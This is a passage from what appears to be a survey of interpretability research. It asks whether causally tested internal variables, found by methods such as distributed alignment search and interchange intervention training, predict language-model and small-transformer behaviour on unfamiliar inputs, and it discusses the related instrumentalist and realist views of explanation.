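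| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | It does so under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt that got past the model's refusal, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked on this run | The same change works on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues place swaps found with distributed alignment search (DAS) on the intervention rung of Pearl's causal ladder. Even a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a "refusal" variable would therefore leave open how the model responds to an untested jailbreak, a prompt designed to make it comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also point out that showing a component can change the output doesn't show that the behaviour depends on it, since other pathways may produce the same result. In new conditions,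 one of those pathways could take over.

An experimenter can rerun a network on the same prompt with one state changed and everything else fixed, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Counterfactual claims about a single prompt are therefore often easy to check, perhaps easier than their rung on the ladder suggests. But rerunning that prompt doesn't check claims about prompts that nobody has run.

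Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often papers go beyond their evidence. They compared the rung of each paper's method with the rung its wording suggests. For example, they counted "predicts" as association, and "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% used wording that allows a stronger reading than the method supports. Most of these were one rung too high, and 12.4% of all scored claims were two too high. The average rate of such wording was 64% in papers that searched for circuits and 35% in applied papers.

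The language model Claude Opus 4.5 produced the scores under human oversight. Seven models then rated every claim independently, with moderate agreement (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The share also depends on how strictly one reads ordinary phrases. It falls to 47% if 12 claims that rest only on conventional verbs or the word "the" count as harmless. The scoring also ignores later qualifications, such as when an abstract says "the circuit" but the paper goes on to allow for other circuits. Joshi and colleagues say the figure should not be used as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. It is better evidence of how easily a reader could mistake a local result for a general one.

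Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach that doesn't require researchers to have the right causal description. Joshi and colleagues summarise this approach and respond to it. On this view, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and judge a method by the behaviour it produces on those tasks. They should give less weight to measures of how well a method describes a model's internals, because a method can score well on these without revealing much about what the network learned.

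Joshi and colleagues reply that this brings back the problem it was meant to avoid. Success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, so the proxy must rule out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These probes failed when the inputs changed. In their view, the training data had not determined which features would generalise.

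The reply shows that a proxy needs an assumption about new conditions, but not that a causal description can do without one. In the handmade network, a causal description that was exact on the tested inputs gave no warning of what happened on other inputs. A pragmatist could also answer that success on many varied proxies is itself evidence, whatever the internal explanation. Joshi and colleagues partly accept this, saying that extensive robustness testing goes some way towards reliable deployment. They add that their framework can help by identifying which changes in the inputs are likely to cause failure, but they leave testing this on failures that haven't happened yet to future work.

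A test that would suit both sides is to predict a model's answers in new conditions, both from a causally tested variable and by other methods, and count each method's errors. Huang and colleagues did this in 2025.

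## Do causally tested features predict a model's errors on unfamiliar inputs?

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared causally tested variables with other warning signs of error, mainly in Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The causal variables usually gave the best predictions on altered versions of familiar prompts. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) repeated the comparison on computer code and found a clear advantage for the causal variables in only one of two models, and for only one kind of change.

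Huang and colleagues first took prompts that the model answered correctly and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where it stored the variables of a high-level model from earlier research. They then altered the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, and checked whether the same variables still controlled the output. They reasoned that a model that solves a task reliably probably has a systematic procedure for it, so a new answer is more likely to be right if the model reaches it by that procedure.

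They used five tasks and altered each in two ways.

| Task | What the model has to do | Alterations | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the name that occurs only once | Names of ancient Chinese poets, in Chinese | 98% → 83% |
| | | A question about a short story | 98% → 71% |
| PriceTag | Judge whether a price lies between two bounds | Another currency symbol | 96% → 91% |
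| | | Typos | 96% → 80% |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Labels not in English | 90% → 86% |
| | | Worked examples from a single country | 90% → 78% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options named Alfa, Bravo and so on | 65% → 60% |
| | | An extra option reading "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to show no knowledge of Harry Potter | Longer passages from the books | 97% → 96% |
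| | | A reworded question | 97% → 92% |

A poster by Huang and colleagues shows that just relabelling the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer. Given an algebra question whose answer is 4, the model correctly picks B (4) when the options are labelled A to D, but picks Delta (6) when the same options are labelled Alpha to Delta.

The researchers deliberately chose alterations that lowered accuracy, so assuming that the model would perform as before leads to errors. Someone who assumed that the IOI procedure would work on the short stories as it had on the original sentences would have mispredicted more than a quarter of the model's answers. The question is whether the model's internal state can be used to identify those answers.

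### Scoring a prediction of errors

Each method gives every answer a score, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. Huang and colleagues judged the methods by AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For $n_+$ right answers with scores $s^+$ and $n_-$ wrong answers with scores $s^-$,

$$\text{AUC-ROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s^+_i > s^-_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s^+_i = s^-_j]\Big).$$

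Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A result well below 0.5 means that the ranking is partly backwards. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows how many right and wrong answers a user would accept at each possible cut-off.)

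The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, usually 1,024 in total. This makes the tasks comparable, but errors are much rarer in use. If a method flagged 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, 89% of the answers it flagged in a balanced set would be wrong. But if the model were 96% accurate, as it was on the longer Harry Potter passages, 1,000 answers would include 40 errors. The method would flag 32 of them along with 96 right answers, so only a quarter of its warnings would be correct, even though its AUC-ROC would be the same.

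### Two ways to use a causal variable

The first method, counterfactual simulation, applies an interchange intervention to each new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and note its answer.
2. Record its internal state in the subspace that DAS found for the variable.
3. Copy that state into the model's runs on several familiar prompts that it answers correctly.
4. For each familiar prompt, use the high-level model to predict the output after the swap.
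5. Score the new answer by the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

The score is therefore the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with the new prompt as the only source.

In IOI, the variable records whether the name that occurs once came first or second. Suppose a new prompt introduces the poets Ouyang Xiu and Li Qingzhao, then mentions Li Qingzhao again, and the model answers "Ouyang Xiu", the first name. If the model used its usual procedure, its state should hold the value "first". Copying that state into a familiar prompt about John and Mary, in either order, should then make the model answer with whichever name came first. If this happens for nearly every familiar prompt, the method predicts that "Ouyang Xiu" is right. If the familiar prompts often keep their original answers, the variable was unclear or missing, and the method predicts an error.

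A second version of the method uses the probability of the first few words of the predicted output, so it doesn't need rules for extracting an answer from the text.

If the model had stored "second" by mistake and answered "Li Qingzhao", its state and answer would agree, and a score based on that agreement would be high even though the answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues say that the expected value can come either from the model's answer or from the new prompt. Taking it from the prompt would catch this error, but it would also give their method the correct position, which the rival methods do not get. A short program could find the name that occurs once, so IOI is useful for testing the idea but is not a practical application of it.

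The second method, value probing, needs no swaps once DAS has found the subspace. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the subspace. On a new prompt, the score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any value. If it gives 0.55 to "first" and 0.45 to "second", the score is 0.55, which suggests that the model does not clearly represent either value. Value probing takes much less computing than running every familiar prompt again. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

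Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. The first was the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the words it produced. They calculated this over the first words of the output and over the answer words alone, each with two settings of temperature, a number that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The second was a correctness probe, a linear classifier trained on internal states from right and wrong answers. Researchers usually take those states from the last word of the prompt because that position often works well, without testing how the states affect the output. Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the causal variables and on background variables, which are the part of the state that remains after removing the causal subspace.

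### Results on the altered prompts

On familiar prompts, causal testing made little difference. Counterfactual simulation scored higher than every confidence score and last-word probe on IOI and RAVEL, but not on the other three tasks. On MMLU, it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence. On PriceTag, it scored 0.907, compared with 0.955 for the last-word probe.

When the prompts changed, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods, but don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The table shows seven of the settings and, for confidence, gives the best of the four versions. This favors confidence, since a user could not know in advance which version would be best.

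| Altered setting | Confidence | Probe on last word | Probe on causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, labels not in English | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
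| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |

The confidence method did clearly better than counterfactual simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages. On the reworded Harry Potter question, counterfactual simulation led by less than the standard deviation across its own runs (0.056), so the two methods did about equally well.

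Comparing the two probe columns is the fairest test of whether causal variables are better signals, because the probes differ only in which part of the network they read. In MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal variable is at the last word of the prompt, which explains why the two scores nearly match. In IOI, PriceTag and RAVEL, the causal variable is elsewhere, and the probe on it did better in all six altered settings. Other research also suggests that a probe may rely on information the model barely uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features most aligned with a probe for true and false statements differed from those that most affected the model's output.

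The reworded IOI task was an exception. A probe on background variables scored 0.749, compared with 0.665 for the probe on the causal variable. The last-word probe scored 0.444, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones more than half the time.

Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the change by drawing the worked examples in RAVEL's prompt from one country at a time. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy stayed at 89%, and confidence (0.933) and counterfactual simulation (0.932) predicted errors about equally well. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score dropped to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. (The single-country scores in the table above match the Suriname figures, but the paper's main results list an accuracy of 78%, which the detailed results give for Panama.) At least for this task, the causal method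 had the largest advantage over confidence where accuracy fell most.

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably signal how it will behave, which is a stronger claim than their results require. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a feature that still perfectly identified the relevant kind of prompt after the prompts were reworded, even though removing the feature affected the output less than before. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024), Kaufmann, Li and colleagues also predicted out-of-distribution behaviour from observation alone.

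### A higher IIA does not always help

If swaps measure how well researchers have located a mechanism, a higher IIA should mean better predictions of error. Huang and colleagues compared layers and subspace sizes and found that this was usually true on familiar prompts, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some early layers had high IIA but predicted errors poorly.

They suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its answer is correct. A variable can strongly affect the output and still be computed correctly in nearly every failure, because the error occurs in a later step. In terms of the argument for projection, the encoding has held but the later steps have not. Huang and colleagues therefore propose error prediction as a second criterion for choosing between two locations with similar IIA.

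### What the experiment predicted

These methods predict whether an answer is right but not what it will be, and they need the model to process the new prompt first. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability should help researchers anticipate failures before they appear in a model's behaviour, for example by finding types of input likely to cause them. Counterfactual simulation is closer to detecting a failure as it happens.

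Steel responded to the extrapolator's circle by comparing two populations only at the stages of a mechanism where they are likely to differ. In counterfactual simulation, the researcher similarly checks one stage of the mechanism on the new prompt and infers the rest. The results support this kind of projection, which uses new evidence about each case. They give much less support to projecting from the original finding alone, because the AI model failed on many altered prompts that the high-level model would have answered correctly.

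The changes were also mild. In every altered setting, the task stayed the same and only details irrelevant to the answer changed, so the high-level model still defined the right answer. Huang and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they measured unfamiliarity against the mechanism instead. They did not test what a model does in a new kind of situation, such as a task for which nobody has proposed a high-level model.

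Even the existing high-level model for MMLU covers only part of the task. It describes how the language model turns a choice between options into a letter, but not how it knows any law or algebra. Huang and colleagues think this may be why confidence predicted errors as well as the causal methods did on familiar MMLU questions. They find the partial success encouraging because it suggests that researchers can predict some of a model's errors without understanding the whole task.

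Most of the evidence comes from one model with eight billion parameters. Counterfactual simulation also predicted errors better than confidence did for Llama-2-13b-chat on familiar RAVEL prompts (0.877 versus 0.649). Huang and colleagues did not run it on their 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation it required.

### The same methods on computer code

Campos and colleagues adapted both methods to a more practical problem. They had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge whether each one was correct, answering only "Yes" or "No". The goal was to predict which verdicts were right. They trained DAS to find six directions in the model's state such that copying the values along them from one run to another would also copy the verdict.

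They then trained the predictors on programs in one language and tested them on another, choosing from Python, C++ and Java. They also switched benchmarks between training and testing, using LiveCodeBench, which contains programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use existing software libraries. The table gives AUC-ROC for each change.

| Method | Qwen, new language | Qwen, puzzles to practical tasks | Qwen, practical tasks to puzzles | gpt-oss, new language |
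|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 | 0.536 |
| Probe on last word | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 | 0.646 |

With a new language, value probing on Qwen beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (margin of error 0.021). On gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. When Campos and colleagues moved from puzzles to practical tasks, both causal methods did worse than chance on Qwen. None of the methods transferred reliably between benchmarks in both directions.

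On Qwen, the subspace that DAS had learned scored between 0.70 and 0.75 in a new language, while random subspaces of the same size scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so the advantage did not come only from using fewer dimensions. Value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation, so the extra swaps added nothing once DAS had found the subspace.

Most of the advantage came from recognising programming problems on which Qwen was an unreliable judge. When Campos and colleagues compared verdicts on programs for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62. The causal methods also did no better than the best of the others at predicting whether the program itself was correct, rather than whether Qwen's verdict was.

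In gpt-oss, a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) did not mean that a subspace could predict the model's errors. In layers 17 to 21, swaps changed the verdict as intended 91% to 95% of the time, but value probing in a new language scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random subspaces. Two earlier layers, where swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, gave better predictions. Campos and colleagues explain that a high IIA shows that the subspace controls the verdict, not that it contains information about whether the verdict is right.

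Their high-level model had only one internal variable, the verdict itself, and did not represent how the AI model assesses a program. Accurately swapping that variable may therefore do little more than swap the answer. The AI models were also mediocre judges, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%, whereas Huang and colleagues mostly chose tasks that their model did well. The case for counterfactual simulation depends on the model having a reliable procedure for familiar inputs, and these models may not have had one. That would explain the weaker results, but it would also limit the method to tasks that a model already does well.

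### Ranking whole models

A developer choosing between models may only need to know which will handle unfamiliar inputs best, without a warning for each answer. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to rank 48 image classifiers by how well they would handle an unfamiliar style of picture. The classifiers, which differed in architecture and training method, sorted photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches into seven classes. The researchers trained each classifier on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth.

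They extracted a circuit for each class in each style and measured how similar the circuits were. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another, and there are $c$ classes, the score is

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} S_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} S_{ij}.$$

The score is high when a classifier uses much the same circuit for dogs in photographs and paintings, and a different one for horses. The calculation uses only pictures in the three training styles, so the developer needs none in the new style.

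The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement) with the ranking by accuracy on the unseen style. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on held-out pictures in the familiar styles, an ordinary behavioural measure, and 0.58 for the best of the three standard methods that compare activations.

This is a true forecast because it comes before the model has processed any input of the new kind. It is also less specific than the predictions of Huang and colleagues. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a high score is evidence about a model as a whole, not about any individual answer. They also had to assume that more accurate models have more stable circuits. They proved a version of this only for perfect accuracy and otherwise relied on the correlation. Their circuits did not have to pass an interchange test of a high-level model, so the result supports examining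 a network's internals more than it supports using interchange tests. *Inside-Out* describes a similar use of circuits to choose and monitor vision models without labelled data.

### Installing a mechanism instead of finding one

In earlier work, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to follow a chosen high-level model and then measured how well the networks generalized. In this method, called interchange intervention training (IIT), the researcher chooses a location for a variable and adjusts the weights until the variable is there, whereas DAS searches a fixed network for the variable.

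Each training step performs an interchange intervention at that location, then changes the weights to bring the network's output closer to the one the high-level model predicts. For a network $\mathcal{N}$ with weights $\theta$, a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ and one variable, training reduces

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(\text{output of } \mathcal{H} \text{ after swap}(b,s),\ \text{output of } \mathcal{N}_\theta \text{ after swap}(b,s)\big).$$

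Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that should output "true" only if both its inputs are true. With inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal to 1 or 0, its hidden units are $0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$ and $0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose the first hidden unit is copied from a run on (1, 0), the source, into a run on (0, 1), the base. The high-level model combines "true" from the source with "true" from the base and predicts "true". But the hidden units are now 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, giving an IIA of 81.25%. After a single IIT update to the weights, all 32 swaps succeeded and the network was still right on every ordinary input.

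The main experiment used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: 0 to 3 for the top right, 4 to 6 for the bottom left, and 7 to 9 for the bottom right. Some digits never appeared in certain positions in the training grids. For example, a 2 could appear at the top left but not at the top right. The test grids included these missing combinations. The high-level model first identifies each digit and then uses the top-left one to choose among the others.

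| Training | Accuracy, training grids | Accuracy, test grids | IIA, training grids | IIA, test grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Extra grids made by swapping digits | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT, swaps only within the same position | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| IIT, swaps between positions too | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |

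The third row is a serious problem for using a high IIA to predict behavior on new inputs. That network passed 99.47% of swaps on the training grids, the highest figure of all, but got almost every test grid wrong. Training had made it implement the high-level model only for the combinations of digit and position it had seen.

The fourth network succeeded because Geiger and colleagues also copied states from one position to another. For example, they could copy the state for a 2 at the top left into the place for the top-right digit's state, then train the network to answer 2 when the top-right position was selected. This trained the network on the missing combinations even though none appeared in its training pictures. Swapping the digits in the pictures gave nearly the same accuracy, so much of the improvement may come from covering the missing cases.

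IIT also helped, but only partly, in a task where a network followed written commands to move around a grid. On commands with new combinations of size and other properties, accuracy rose from 42% with ordinary training to 66%. On new directions of travel, it rose from 0% to 0.26%. Adding a second objective, which trained the network to make the variables readable by a simple classifier, raised these figures to 75% and 15%. In a task that required judging whether one sentence follows from another, IIT brought a network based on BERT to nearly 100% accuracy and IIA. Training on extra sentences gave equally good accuracy but very low IIA, so the network did not need the chosen mechanism to answer well on that task.

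Later researchers have mostly used IIT for other purposes. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions on networks, supports it as a standard option. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to build known causal relationships into a network that predicts glucose in patients with type 1 diabetes. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to write explanations of a classifier's decisions. Part of that network is trained with an IIT objective to respond to swaps as the classifier does.

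Comparing networks trained with and without IIT can show whether the extra training improves generalization. Huang and colleagues instead took a model whose training they had not influenced, found a variable in it, and tested whether it predicted the model's errors. Success with IIT doesn't show that a mechanism found in an ordinary network will generalize, because IIT also changes which cases the network is trained on. A high IIA is also less informative after IIT, because the training directly targets that score. A fair test after IIT therefore needs kinds of swaps or inputs that the training left out.

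## Can correlations predict behaviour where interventions mislead?

Huang and colleagues looked for features that control a model's output and used them to predict its errors. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) extended a workshop paper by Kaufmann and colleagues. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and looked for any internal pattern on familiar inputs that correlated with a particular way of handling unfamiliar ones, whether or not it controlled the output. They found one, but in some of the networks, disrupting it strengthened the behaviour it predicted.

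### Two rules for the same strings

Each network had to label strings of up to 40 opening and closing brackets as true or false. Under a counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Half the training strings satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither, so a network could label them all correctly using either rule.

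The rules disagree about `())(`. It has two brackets of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule. But its third bracket has nothing to close, so it is false under the nesting rule. We can check this by tracking the depth at each position $j$, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones:

$$d(j) = o(j) - c(j).$$

For `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. A string is properly nested if its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. A position with negative depth is a violation.

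Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 strings like this one, with equal counts and at least one violation. The networks had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in random starting weights, the order of training strings, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero during training. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar ones, 66 networks answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, and 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time, close to what the nesting rule requires. The other 176 fell in between. This is Goodman's problem in trained networks, because their answers to familiar strings gave almost no hint of these differences.

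Eighteen of the networks followed a third rule, labelling an unfamiliar string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a similar phase early in training. Li and colleagues infer that the rule is left over from that phase, that the 18 networks learned to override it only on familiar strings, and that weight decay normally removes it.

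The evidence for this history is indirect, because it comes from the networks' answers at different points in training and the researchers did not isolate the components responsible. But the behaviour itself is clear. In these networks, something outside the mechanism took over the answer during ordinary training, whereas in the handmade network this could happen only after someone added a unit.

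### Heads that track violations

The networks give their answer at a marker after the last bracket. At that point, each attention head assigns a weight to every earlier position, which determines how much information it takes from there. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights separate violations from other positions. Such a head has some threshold $t$ for which

$$a(j) \ge t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad d(j) < 0,$$

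where $a(j)$ is the weight on position $j$, or else it shows the reverse pattern, with the higher weights on the positions that are not violations. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

Nearly all of these heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives the higher weights to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise gives the higher weights to the other positions. On `())(`, which ends at depth zero, the two types have opposite patterns:

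| | 1st bracket | 2nd bracket | 3rd bracket | 4th bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Violation-detecting head | low | low | high | low |
| Sign-matching head | high | high | low | high |

Counting is enough to label familiar strings, so a network that tracks violations of the nesting rule on them is doing more than it needs to. Li and colleagues guessed that a network with a head that tracks violations, called a hierarchical head, would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most unfamiliar strings false, as the rule requires. About a third of the networks that behaved this way had no hierarchical head, so looking for the head would not have identified them.

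For a stricter test, the researchers predicted which held-out networks would follow the nesting rule. The table gives each predictor's AUC-ROC, where guessing scores 0.5. In the last column, the held-out networks had a combination of number of layers and weight decay that did not appear in the data used to fit the predictors.

| Predictor | Random held-out networks | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
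| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings alone gave the best predictions for random held-out networks, so there was little practical reason to look inside those networks. When the settings were new, they were close to useless as predictors, but the internal patterns still helped. The five statistics, which included the largest weight and the share of weight on the last tenth of the string, did not involve nesting, yet they predicted at least as well as the hierarchical heads. Accurate prediction therefore did not depend on understanding what the heads do. That understanding was useful because it suggested a prediction in advance, whereas the statistics were useful only after a classifier had learned from networks whose answers to unfamiliar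 strings were already known.

### What the ablations showed

To test whether the networks relied on these patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all preceding positions. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if those heads help implement it. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so those heads had been suppressing the rule, even though they predicted it about as well as the violation-detecting heads did. Ablating one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

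However, the reversal appears only when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. If they use behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tends to weaken the nesting rule. One reason may be that heads can change role, since a quarter of the sign-matching heads on familiar strings became violation detectors on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who had only familiar strings could have used the heads to predict the rule, but could not have known which heads would suppress it.

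On familiar strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who tested only familiar strings might conclude that the attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere.

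A simpler explanation is also possible. A head with equal weights averages over the string. If an opening bracket contributes +1 and a closing bracket −1, the average is zero exactly when the counts are equal, which is enough to label every familiar string. Under either explanation, a component that seems unimportant on familiar inputs may matter a lot on others.

Interventions can mislead for other reasons too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that common interventions often push a network's internal state outside its usual range, so the response may reveal little about how the network normally works. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and finds that a score based on interventions can be higher for the circuit that reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well.

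### Forming questions in English

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turned statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should become "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These were always the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

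The networks shared one architecture and differed essentially only in their random seeds. In 59 of them, at least one early head gave substantial weight to the main auxiliary on most familiar sentences. Having such a head predicted use of the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, but far from perfectly. The reported precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply that 45 of these 59 networks mostly used the rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 networks without such a head.

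This head is also harder to interpret than the bracket heads. On familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first one, so we could equally describe the head as finding the first auxiliary, which would suggest the opposite prediction. The researchers had to observe the networks on unfamiliar sentences to learn which description gave the better prediction.

Ablating these heads shifted use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences remained perfect. The heads therefore predicted the rule without detectably affecting it, but the kind of reversal seen with brackets did not occur. So Li and colleagues treat the bracket reversal as proof that such cases exist, and do not claim that it is general.

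### From many networks to one

None of these experiments tested a full high-level model by interchange interventions. Such a test might have separated the two bracket rules using only familiar strings. Suppose the high-level model for nesting has one variable for equal counts and another for violations, and outputs "true" if the counts are equal and there is no violation. Let the base be `(())`, which satisfies both rules, and the source `()))`, which satisfies neither. Copying the violation variable from the source into the base combines equal counts with a violation. No training string has that combination, and the high-level model predicts "false" for it. A network that only counts has no violation variable, so there is no reason to expect its output to change to "false". The results of Li and colleagues are therefore a warning about ablation, and they leave open how well interchange interventions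 would have predicted the networks' behaviour.

Li and colleagues' method also requires many networks, because one network can't show that networks with a certain head tend to follow a certain rule. Training hundreds of tiny transformers takes little compute, but nobody trains hundreds of copies of a leading language model to compare them. Li and colleagues add that single heads and random variation may matter less in large models.

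So far, there is little sign that reading a large model's internal state gives a similar advantage. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of unexpected behaviour from language models and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. They asked AI agents to predict the effects of the edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

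### Does the mechanism have to be real?

Li and colleagues defend their approach with instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory should predict what we observe, whether or not the things it mentions exist. Realists hold that successful theories describe real things, such as quarks. For an instrumentalist, "this network represents nesting" can be useful in a researcher's model of the network even if no component carries out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues compare their method with twin studies, which reveal much about heredity without altering anyone's genes. Editing a single gene can be less informative because it may disrupt unrelated processes.

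*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a realist position, defining mechanistic interpretability as a search for falsifiable explanations of the actual causal mechanisms in a network. The rule about hierarchical heads is falsifiable, but it would not count as a mechanistic explanation under this definition.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish explanations that describe what is really there from those that merely serve a purpose. For example, a probe can read parts of speech from BERT with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information such probes use hardly affects BERT's word predictions. Joshi and colleagues are themselves closer to structuralism, the view that science discovers stable relations but may never settle what the related things are. On this view, two descriptions of a network that agree under every available test would count as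 equivalent.

They worry mainly that if we rely on whatever works, we won't know when it will stop working. In the bracket networks, for example, training settings were the best predictor until the settings were new, and then they failed. The hierarchical heads also lost some accuracy. Like Woodward's barometer, they could also fail under an intervention. If a developer trained networks specifically to have hierarchical heads, the heads might appear without the nesting rule.

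An instrumentalist can reply that causal findings also fail in new conditions. The effects of ablation on familiar strings poorly predicted its effects on unfamiliar ones, and some heads changed role. Lee and colleagues rate the analysis of attention as failing all three of their standards for interpretability (falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction), yet it did predict behaviour in these small networks. A correlation may be enough to forecast how networks from the same training process will behave. The realist case is stronger when there is only one network, or when someone is going to change it.

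*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) proposes a test that both sides can accept. If an interpretation has identified a real mechanism, it should predict behaviour on new inputs chosen to preserve that mechanism while breaking competing shortcuts. Checking an explanation only on the kind of data used to produce it can create an illusion of understanding.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

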